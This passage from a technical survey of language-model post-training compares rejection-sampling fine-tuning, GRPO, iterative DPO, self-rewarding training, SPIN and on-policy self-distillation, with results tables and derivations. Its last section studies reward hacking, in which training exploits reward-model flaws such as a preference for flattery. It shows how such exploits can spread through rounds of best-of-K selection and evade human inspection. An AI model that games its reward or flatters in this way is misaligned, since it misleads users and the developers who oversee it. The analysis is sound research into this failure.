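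Chaudhry also tested fresher samples by running three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, with new samples from the latest model in each round. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. This is a rough estimate of how much the age of the samples matters, because the iterated version also trained on more responses and for more steps, and evaluating a model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The samples were also refreshed only three times, compared with 300 times in GRPO.

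Other experiments support this. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* changed only the preference pairs used in DPO training. With pairs from a fixed preference dataset, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones 49.7% of the time. With pairs of the model's own samples, ranked by a reward model trained on the same dataset, they won 56.1% of the time. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for GRPO and two of its variants when the number of updates per batch of samples rose from 4 to 16.

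Clipping helped RAFT++ on slightly stale samples, and Chaudhry's RFT took between 1,664 and 6,920 steps on old samples without it. But clipping cannot explain why his GRPO did well, because that version took only one step per batch, which kept the probability ratios at about 1 and left clipping with no effect.

RFT may have memorised its training responses, because it had only 100 prompts and made several passes over the same responses. GRPO had equally few prompts and returned to each about 24 times, but always with new responses. A small prompt set is therefore not enough to prevent learning, though it may make stale samples more harmful. The excess of easy problems in RFT's training data could also have held it back. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT has the same bias, but each new round would reduce it as the model begins to solve harder problems. Neither study tested a limit on responses per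 prompt or used the other's models or tasks.

Samineni and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on learning from failures. They observed that with a verifier, GRPO has only two weights per prompt, one for all correct responses and one for all incorrect ones. If the KL penalty is off and the ratios stay within their limits, the update is a weighted form of SFT that raises the log-probability of successes and lowers that of failures. They then gave both groups equal weight and sampled from the current policy throughout training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

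| Test and model | Successes only | Successes and failures | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.7 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

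Training on failures as well raised GSM8K scores by 1.4 to 5.8 points for every model. On Countdown, it helped one model a great deal and made two others slightly or moderately worse. Samineni and colleagues conclude that GRPO is in effect filtered SFT. This describes the update fairly, but the version of filtered SFT that best matches GRPO also lowers the probability of failures, which ordinary SFT never does.

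Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, argue that this explicit push is unnecessary. Their method, POPO, trains only on correct responses from the current policy. Because probabilities must sum to 1, making these responses more likely makes the rest less likely, an effect they call an implicit negative gradient. But the rest includes correct responses that the model did not sample, so this effect cannot replace a verifier's judgement of failures. POPO also adds an entropy bonus and keeps the policy close to a moving average of itself. It reached 36.67% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 30.00% for GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30.

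Given these results, stale samples are the most likely reason for much of the disagreement. Selection on fresh samples comes within a few points of GRPO in most tests, and failures account for some of the remaining difference. Chaudhry says that his results do not contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, and he did not run the decisive experiment, which would be RFT on his prompts with new samples at every step. About 70% of his gap therefore remains unexplained. It could come from failures, GRPO's 300 refreshes, its higher learning rate, or a combination of these.

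### Longer responses

Training on failures also tends to make responses longer. The original form of GRPO averages the loss on each response over its tokens, so it penalizes a long wrong response less per token than a short one. For example, an advantage of −0.58 works out to −0.0058 per token in a 100-token response, but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token response. Samineni and colleagues found that wrong responses on Countdown grew much longer when training included failures and stayed about as long as correct ones when it didn't. They argue that developers have mistaken this added length for better reasoning.

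The averaging cannot be the whole cause. Chaudhry's GRPO gave every token in the batch the same weight regardless of response length, and the responses still grew longer.

### Failures in old samples

If failures are useful, it is tempting to add them to the stored samples that RFT and similar methods train on. Doing this naively can destroy the model. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show why. With rewards of 1 and −1 and samples from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, plain REINFORCE maximises

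$$\sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{y \text{ incorrect}} \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The first sum has a maximum, which the policy reaches by imitating the correct responses, but the second has no limit. Lowering a failed response's log-probability from −50 to −100 improves the objective, and lowering it to −200 improves it further, even though the model would never have written that response again anyway. Fresh samples correct this problem because a response that has become very unlikely no longer turns up in the data.

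Their method, TOPR, keeps ordinary SFT on the correct responses and multiplies the gradient of each failure by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)},\; 1\right)$$

Once a failed sample is a tenth as likely as when the model generated it, its weight in the update is also a tenth of what it was, so training pushes against failures less as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

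Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, with 16 stored responses to each GSM8K problem. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its responses were unusable. PPO stopped improving because most of the samples had moved outside its clipping range. DPO did better, though not as well as TOPR. Training on correct responses alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than TOPR.

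TOPR worked best when successes made up about 10% to 20% of the total weight and failures the rest, and its accuracy dropped markedly once successes exceeded half. Zhu and colleagues arrived at a similar balance with fresh samples. They gave each success a tenth of the weight of a failure, which puts 23% of the weight on successes if three quarters of the responses are correct. On MATH, this version matched PPO's 76.6% accuracy with one attempt per problem and kept nearly all of the base model's variety.

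In runs that resampled in rounds, Le Roux and colleagues kept only one correct response per problem and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen failures. On GSM8K this gave 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for responses drawn at random. It worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where correct responses were scarce and discarding any of them hurt training. RAFT also keeps one winner but discards the failures.

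Several papers from 2026 examine how the age of samples affects learning from failures. In a small test on Countdown with Qwen3-1.7B, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on fixed samples was stable only without negative rewards. With fresh samples the order reversed, and training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with rewards centred on the group's average, as in GRPO. Discarding failures is therefore a sensible precaution for RFT, which trains on old samples for a long time, but a poor choice for a method that resamples constantly.

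*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse in its experiments to failed responses containing a token that has become very unlikely under the current policy. Removing the text after such tokens from the loss prevented collapse, while removing only the tokens did not. The current model would hardly ever reach the point where that text begins.

Training on failures can also do harm when the samples are fresh, if correct and incorrect responses resemble each other. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that if all the gradients in a group point in similar directions and the failures' gradients are large enough, an update lowers the probability of every response, including the correct ones. This is the reinforcement learning counterpart of likelihood displacement in DPO.

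A last difficulty is that the label "wrong" is coarse. A response with nine correct steps and one mistake gets the same negative advantage as nonsense, and Xiong and colleagues suggest this as a reason REINFORCE did poorly. Sometimes, though, "wrong" is a more reliable label than "correct". A program may be able to reject an answer that breaks a known constraint but unable to confirm that an answer satisfying it is correct. For such cases, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains the model to avoid rejected responses and treats the others as unlabelled, not as correct. It reports better results than standard methods, which reinforce everything that passes the check. RAFT would have the same problem as those methods, because it would imitate wrong answers that the program had failed to reject.

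## Methods in which the model is its own judge, opponent or teacher

RAFT, RRHF and GRPO learn from scores given by a reward model or verifier. Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that also train on a model's own output but rely less on these scores. The model grades its own responses, learns to prefer a dataset's responses to its own, or corrects its responses token by token while seeing the solution in its prompt. The first two methods build on iterative DPO, which still uses outside scores but collects new samples in every round.

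### Iterative DPO

The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which often come from other models. During training, the policy's own responses can become very different from those in the pairs. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a training run by Anthropic in which the ratio of a response's new probability to its original one averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

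The recipe of Dong and colleagues keeps RAFT's rounds of sampling and scoring, but it trains on two of the K responses instead of one:

1. Sample K responses to each of 20,000 prompts, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7.
2. Score them with a reward model, and pair the best response with the worst. Drop the pair if the two are identical.
3. Run DPO on all the pairs collected so far, starting from the latest model and using the SFT model as the reference. The updated model generates the next round's samples.

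The paper gives K, the number of samples, as 8 in one passage and 16 in another. According to its theory, pairs should come from two policies that differ as much as possible while both stay near the current one. Best-of-K and worst-of-K selection meet this requirement, since at K = 8 the KL divergence of each from the current policy is at most 1.20.

The experiment started from LLaMA-3-8B and ran for three rounds. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 is a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard is a second test of chat ability.

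| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |

Fresh samples helped a lot in conversation but very little in mathematics. The chat scores also depend on the judge. The same model scored 37.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with a different configuration of the GPT-4 evaluator. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that iterative DPO consistently beats DPO on fixed pairs but requires repeated generation and scoring. In its experiments, a separately trained reward model ranked newly generated samples more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, which is a good reason to keep using an outside model for ranking.

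For mathematics, the loss needed another term. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, paired correct solutions $y_w$ with incorrect ones $y_l$ and minimised

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The second term is a length-normalised SFT loss on the correct solution, with α set to 1. Llama-2-70b-chat generated 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem. The human-written solution was added to the correct ones, and 10 pairs were formed per problem. The table shows accuracy after one round of training with different parts of the loss.

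| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO term only | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions only | 65.2% |
| Both terms | 73.1% |

SFT alone on correct solutions raised the log-probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones. DPO alone made correct solutions less likely, another case of likelihood displacement. Combining the two loss terms made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

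Three more rounds raised accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so new samples from a better model helped more than additional pairs from the old one. Xiong and colleagues found that iterative DPO did worse than RAFT on mathematics, but the DPO loss they described had no SFT term. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that adding one could have narrowed or reversed that gap.

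### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) kept this loop but removed the outside reward model. They wanted a judge that would improve during training, unlike a frozen reward model.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" first trained Llama 2 70B by SFT on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times, giving up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average of the three grades was the response's reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair, unless they tied, and the model was trained on these pairs with the standard DPO loss.

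| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT only) | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the average response also grew to 2.3 times its original length, and this version of the benchmark does not adjust for length. Human comparisons on 50 prompts supported the trend, although the judges were the paper's authors. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

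Most of the model's improvement as a judge came before it began to reward itself. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% without the grading examples, 78.7% after training on them, and 81.7% after two rounds of self-training. The method still depended on human preferences, because people had ranked the responses in those examples and the team kept only the model-written grades that matched their rankings. A version trained without the grading examples gave nearly every response a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in its first round, compared with 3,964 for the version trained with them.

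Yuan and colleagues also tried SFT on the model's own top-scoring responses instead of DPO on pairs. They added 11,254 responses with full marks to the original training data, but the new model did no better than the SFT model, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%.

Later work has mostly criticised the model's judging. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), self-rewarding training neglects the model's skill as a judge, so its feedback stops improving and the policy learns to exploit it. A successor called Meta-Rewarding also has the model evaluate its own judgements and trains it on those evaluations. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026)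 warns that model judges can favour models similar to themselves and sometimes invent criteria. The bias towards similar models matters most when a model judges its own responses.

A simplified case shows how far a model can get with no outside information at all. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which a response's reward is its own log-probability under the current policy $\pi_t$. Substituting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective gives

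$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Responses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 move to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature over whole responses. It helps if the most likely response is already the best one and does harm otherwise. Having the model read and grade the responses can work better, but only where it recognises good responses more reliably than it writes them.

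### Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN)

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, dispensed with grading. SPIN starts with an ordinary SFT dataset of prompts and human-written responses. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt. The dataset's response $y$ always wins the pair, and the model's own always loses. The new model minimises the average of

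$$\ell\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which documents a software toolkit for this kind of training, points out that the loss is the DPO loss with λ in place of β. The reference model changes after every round. Chen and colleagues describe the process as a game in which the new model learns to distinguish human responses from its predecessor's, then replaces its predecessor as the opponent.

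They prove that training can stop only when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the dataset's. At that point, $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, so no change to the model can separate them on average. Until then, a perfectly trained round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose the dataset contains one response 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, while the model initially writes each half the time. With λ = 2, the first response's probability rises to 67%, 74% and 77% over three rounds. With λ = 1, it would reach 80% in one round. In practice, the dataset is finite, so a model can memorise the responses in it and keep separating them from its own after it should have stopped.

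Ordinary SFT has the same target as SPIN. The two methods also start each round by updating the model in the same direction, because the gradient of $\log \pi_t(y')$ averages to zero over the model's own samples and leaves only the SFT gradient on $y$. They differ in later steps, when SPIN keeps lowering the probability of responses the model generated at the start of the round.

The SPIN experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset. Two more passes of SFT over the data improved the model's average score on six benchmarks by no more than one point. SPIN used 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and raised the average from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later gains were smaller. After one round, SPIN matched the average of a model trained by DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled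 by GPT-4, and after two rounds it exceeded that average.

The winning responses in this experiment came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were generated with OpenAI's models rather than written by people, so SPIN was teaching a small model to imitate a stronger one. The results are good evidence that SPIN extracts more from a dataset than repeated SFT does, but they do not show that a weak model can become strong by playing against itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset limits what the model can learn.

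### On-policy self-distillation

The methods so far evaluate a response as a whole. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) instead gives each token its own target, which the same model produces when its prompt includes additional text.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use two copies of one model. The student's prompt contains only the problem $x$. The teacher's prompt also contains a worked solution $z$ and asks for a new solution in the model's own words. Training then repeats these steps:

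1. The student writes one response, $y$.
2. Both copies process that response and give a probability for every possible next token at each position. The teacher writes nothing.
3. Training changes the student's probabilities to bring them closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the average divergence between the two sets of probabilities along the student's response:

$$L_{\mathrm{OPSD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

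The teacher $\pi_0$ stays fixed at the initial model, which made training more stable.

Suppose at some position the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The gradient lowers the first token's raw score in proportion to 0.4 and raises the second's by the same amount. This update is the same whichever token the student wrote and whether or not its final answer was correct. RAFT, by contrast, gives every token of a winning response the same weight.

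STaR also put the answer in the prompt after a failed attempt, but then trained the model to imitate the text it wrote with that hint. In OPSD, the student writes without any hint, so the training is on-policy.

An idealised teacher makes clear what the token-level signal should measure. Imagine that the additional text says only that the response will be correct, and that the model makes perfect use of this fact. Write $V$ for the probability that the student will finish with a correct answer from a given point. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's is then

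$$\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{correct})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

A token that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 10% has a log-ratio of −1.61, and one that leaves the chance unchanged has a log-ratio of 0. This signal would identify the mistake in an otherwise sound response, which GRPO cannot do because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. A real teacher only approximates these ratios, because its token probabilities depend on the solution's wording as well as the logic.

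### OPSD compared with GRPO

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. For each problem, OPSD generated one response of at most 1,024 tokens, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The table shows accuracy averaged over three sets of competition problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | Before training | SFT on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
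|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The smallest model clearly improved. On the two larger ones, OPSD leads GRPO by less than a point, and only when the best checkpoint is chosen separately for each benchmark. At step 100, OPSD is behind GRPO's best result. OPSD's strongest advantage is that it needed up to 125 times less text per problem. The dataset also suited GRPO badly, because within 100 steps more than half of its batches for the 1.7B model had no variation in reward and so gave no training signal.

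SFT on the same solutions made all three models worse, so the solutions were more useful in the teacher's prompt than as text to imitate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the solutions' concise style, which shortened the models' reasoning.

OPSD was sensitive to how the divergence was calculated and how long training lasted. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so" had a much larger average divergence than mathematical terms (0.85 against 0.14 for the smallest model), so style would have dominated the training. The team capped the contribution of each possible token, which prevented a collapse in accuracy, although training for more than 100 steps could still cause one. On AIME 2025, 50 steps of training raised the smallest model's accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% when the divergence took the teacher's distribution first, as in the formula above, but only to 37.5% when it took the student's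 first.

Matching the full distribution also worked better than using only the token that the student wrote. The 4B model solved 84.1% of AIME 2025 problems in eight attempts with the full distribution and 82.1% with the sampled token, but matching the full distribution needs more memory. Longer student responses did not consistently help, probably because the teacher's predictions come to agree with the student's once both are based on a long stretch of the same text.

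### Feedback and demonstrations in place of a solution

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a similar method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), for tasks without worked solutions. After a program fails, the teacher's prompt includes the error message or the failed test. If another sample for the same problem succeeded, it includes that sample as a model solution. SDPO then replaces GRPO's advantage with

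$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $f$ is the feedback. The advantage is negative at tokens that become less likely once the feedback is in the prompt. Computing it requires one more pass over the response but no additional text generation.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many samples. Error messages let SDPO learn from problems the model has never solved, while RAFT and GRPO can't learn from such problems until a sample succeeds. On very hard problems, which the starting model solved less than 3% of the time when given 64 attempts, training with SDPO on one problem at a time found solutions with a third as many attempts as best-of-K sampling.

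A second experiment tested models on science questions and tool use with only right-or-wrong scores, so successful samples had to serve as feedback for the failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Most of the difference comes from Olmo3-7B on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Over the other nine combinations of model and subject, SDPO led by about one point on average and scored lower than GRPO in three. The evidence for SDPO is therefore much stronger on tasks that provide written feedback.

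Demonstrations can replace feedback. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert's example in the teacher's prompt and found that the student learned new tasks better and forgot less of its earlier skills than with SFT on the examples. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT on a single task, which suggests that the benefit may lie in what a model retains as it learns several tasks in turn.

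Other variants need less outside information. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists instructions to be concise and solutions chosen by majority vote among the model's own answers, neither of which requires a known answer. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the teacher a list of grading criteria, so the method can be used for writing tasks that no verifier can check. It reports that the direction of the KL divergence matters mainly on tasks unlike the training data, a milder finding than Zhao and colleagues' in mathematics.

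### When the teacher does harm

A teacher that has the solution in its prompt can skip steps that the student still needs, such as writing "let me check this". The student learns to skip these checks too, but at test time it doesn't have the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, connects this to the "imitation gap" in robotics, where a learner that copies an expert with better information can end up with a provably poor policy. The review describes experiments in which such information lowered the accuracy of models trained for long reasoning by up to a relative 17%, but helped ordinary instruction-tuned models. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also cites evidence that the training can suppress verification and self-correction.

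The broadest test of on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) so far also has the most negative results. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments in mathematics and programming with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. OPSD improved reasoning only under narrow conditions. Otherwise, it lengthened responses without improving them, lowered accuracy, or caused the model to collapse. The size of the teacher's token-level signal did not predict whether the trained model would improve.

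Li and colleagues also found that the signal depended on whether teacher and student were in the same reasoning mode and on the teacher's whole prompt, not just on the content of the solution. Qwen3 models can write with or without a long "thinking" phase. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, the student wrote without it, while the teacher's prompt had it switched on. All the tests after training used thinking mode. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the difference in mode, not from the solutions. The same view appears in the subtitle of *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), which calls such teachers "thinking switches". The natural control would be a teacher in thinking mode without the solution.

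*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) responds to these problems by using a verifier to set the direction of the update, and uses the gap between teacher and student only to set how strongly each token is updated. The student no longer copies the teacher's distribution, so it is less likely to copy the teacher's shortcuts. *VASPO* (2026) also treats the verifier's reward and the teacher's probabilities as complementary signals. Plain OPSD never checks whether the student's answer is correct, which Zhao and colleagues suggest improving. They also expect the method to fail on problems so hard that the model can't follow the solution even with it in the prompt.

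### How the methods compare

The table sets the four types beside RAFT and RRHF.

| Method | Where the signal comes from | What it applies to | Use of rejected samples | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Reward model or verifier | Whole response | None | Every batch of prompts |
| RRHF | Reward model | Whole response | All, through their order | Usually never |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model or verifier | Whole response | The worst sample, or incorrect ones | Every round |
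| Self-rewarding | The model's own grades | Whole response | The lowest-graded sample | Every round |
| SPIN | A dataset of responses | Whole response | Every sample is a rejected one | Every round |
| OPSD | The same model with more information | Each token | No selection, so all samples count | Every training step |

Of these methods, iterative DPO is the closest to the older ones. Pang and colleagues' loss combines a DPO term with an SFT term. Without the DPO term, it is SFT on correct samples, which is RAFT with a verifier. If RRHF's $\max(0,\, p_l - p_w)$ replaces the DPO term, the result is RRHF on two of the K responses, with new samples in every round.

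The same substitutions turn self-rewarding training into RAFT or RRHF with the policy as its own reward model. Yuan and colleagues tried something close to this version of RAFT in an SFT experiment, which was unsuccessful. But they kept every response with full marks instead of one per prompt and mixed them with the original data, so repeated rounds of best-of-K selection might still have worked.

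SPIN has no setting that makes it equivalent to RAFT, because it always treats the model's own samples as the rejected responses. Without those samples, it becomes ordinary SFT on the dataset. SPIN's data is a special case of RRHF's, with two responses per prompt and the dataset's response always ranked first, but the two methods use different losses.

OPSD becomes RAFT with a verifier only if its signal changes. Zhao and colleagues show that the sampled-token version is a policy gradient in which each token's reward is the log-ratio between teacher and student. Replacing that reward with 1 for every token in a correct response and 0 for every token in an incorrect one gives SFT on the correct samples. Even with the original signal, the idealised teacher has the same distribution as the samples a verifier accepts, since multiplying its token probabilities along a response gives $\pi(y \mid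 x)/p$ for a correct response and zero for an incorrect one. No setting yields RRHF, because OPSD never compares the probabilities of two responses.

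## Reward errors, lost variety and the reach of the model's own samples

A model that trains on its own best responses inherits the mistakes of whatever picked them, whether that was a reward model, a verifier or the model itself. Over many rounds, it tends to write fewer kinds of response. It also can't learn from good responses it never produces.

### Does ranking protect against reward errors?

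Reward hacking occurs when training exploits flaws in the reward, raising the score while the responses get worse. Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT helps limit it. Because RAFT uses only the order of the rewards, a hugely inflated score has no more influence than a slightly inflated one. Each round also produces a set of top-ranked responses that a developer can read, and so notice if the reward model has started to reward something odd.

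The counterargument is that neither feature limits how bad an exploit can be. If the reward model wrongly ranks a harmful response first, RAFT trains on it with full weight. Inspection covers only the training prompts, and training may make the model more likely to misbehave on inputs that nobody has tested.

Ranking removes errors in the size of the rewards, but not errors in their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that puts all responses in the right order is optimal for best-of-K, whatever numbers it assigns. In RLHF, such a reward model can do worse than a less accurate one. Dong and colleagues' tests with random errors are weak evidence about the effects of ordering errors, because random errors mostly cancel out over many prompts, while a reward model that overrates flattery does so every time.

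Selection can spread such an error only so fast. Best-of-K makes any response at most K times as likely, a fact that Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use to bound the damage from reward errors. But the limit applies to one round, and perfect rounds compound. Suppose that one response in 100,000 contains an exploit that the reward model ranks above everything else. With K = 32 and perfect training, the exploit spreads like this:

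| Round | Share of winners with the exploit | Number among 2,048 winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21 |
| 3 | 28% | 572 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 2,048 |

Someone who reads 100 random winners has a 64% chance of seeing the exploit in round 2 and is practically certain to see it in round 3. Inspection is therefore a defence, but only if the reader recognises the exploit. This is a serious limitation because reward models learn from human comparisons, and an error that people share, such as a weakness for confident prose, will look fine to the inspector too. The counterargument is also right about untested inputs, which the winners don't cover.

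### True reward against measured reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of selecting too strongly for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A small model then selected the best of K responses, and the large model's score counted as the true reward.

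The true reward rose at first, then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of K up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true rewards. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

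According to the formula, the true reward returns to its starting value once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Repeated selection can therefore erase the gain much more easily than a single round can. If the peak comes at K = 19, a single round would need a K of about 8,000 to lose the whole gain. But three perfect rounds of best-of-19 are equivalent to best-of-6,859. Two rounds would lose about a third of the gain, and three would lose nearly all of it.

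Unlike real labels, those Gao and colleagues used contained no noise. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues with 25% label noise, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-K got worse once K exceeded 16.

RAFT runs apply much less pressure than this arithmetic suggests, since the trained policy earns less reward than even one perfect round would give it. In Dong and colleagues' human evaluation, RAFT with K = 32 won 40 comparisons against RAFT with K = 8, lost 24 and tied 36. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that stricter selection still helped, and there is no sign that it hurt. The danger has appeared in practice, though, as RRHF drifted into friendly, empty replies when it resampled every 32 steps.

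### Where the turning point lies

In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply this "winner's curse" to best-of-K. They prove that as K grows, the average true reward must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

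A made-up reward model illustrates the rise and fall. Suppose a response's true quality equals its quantile under the reward model, except in the top 5%, where the scores are mistakes and the true quality is 0. The average true quality of the winner is then $\frac{K}{K+1}\,0.95^{K+1}$:

| K | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

This reward model is right about 95% of responses, and best-of-32 is still far worse than taking one response at random.

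For problems with a correct answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a contest. Best-of-K succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the reward model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct responses, and with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for incorrect ones. The best of many samples lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$ above its mean, so the two maxima meet when K reaches a value $K^{*}$ given by

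$$\log K^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

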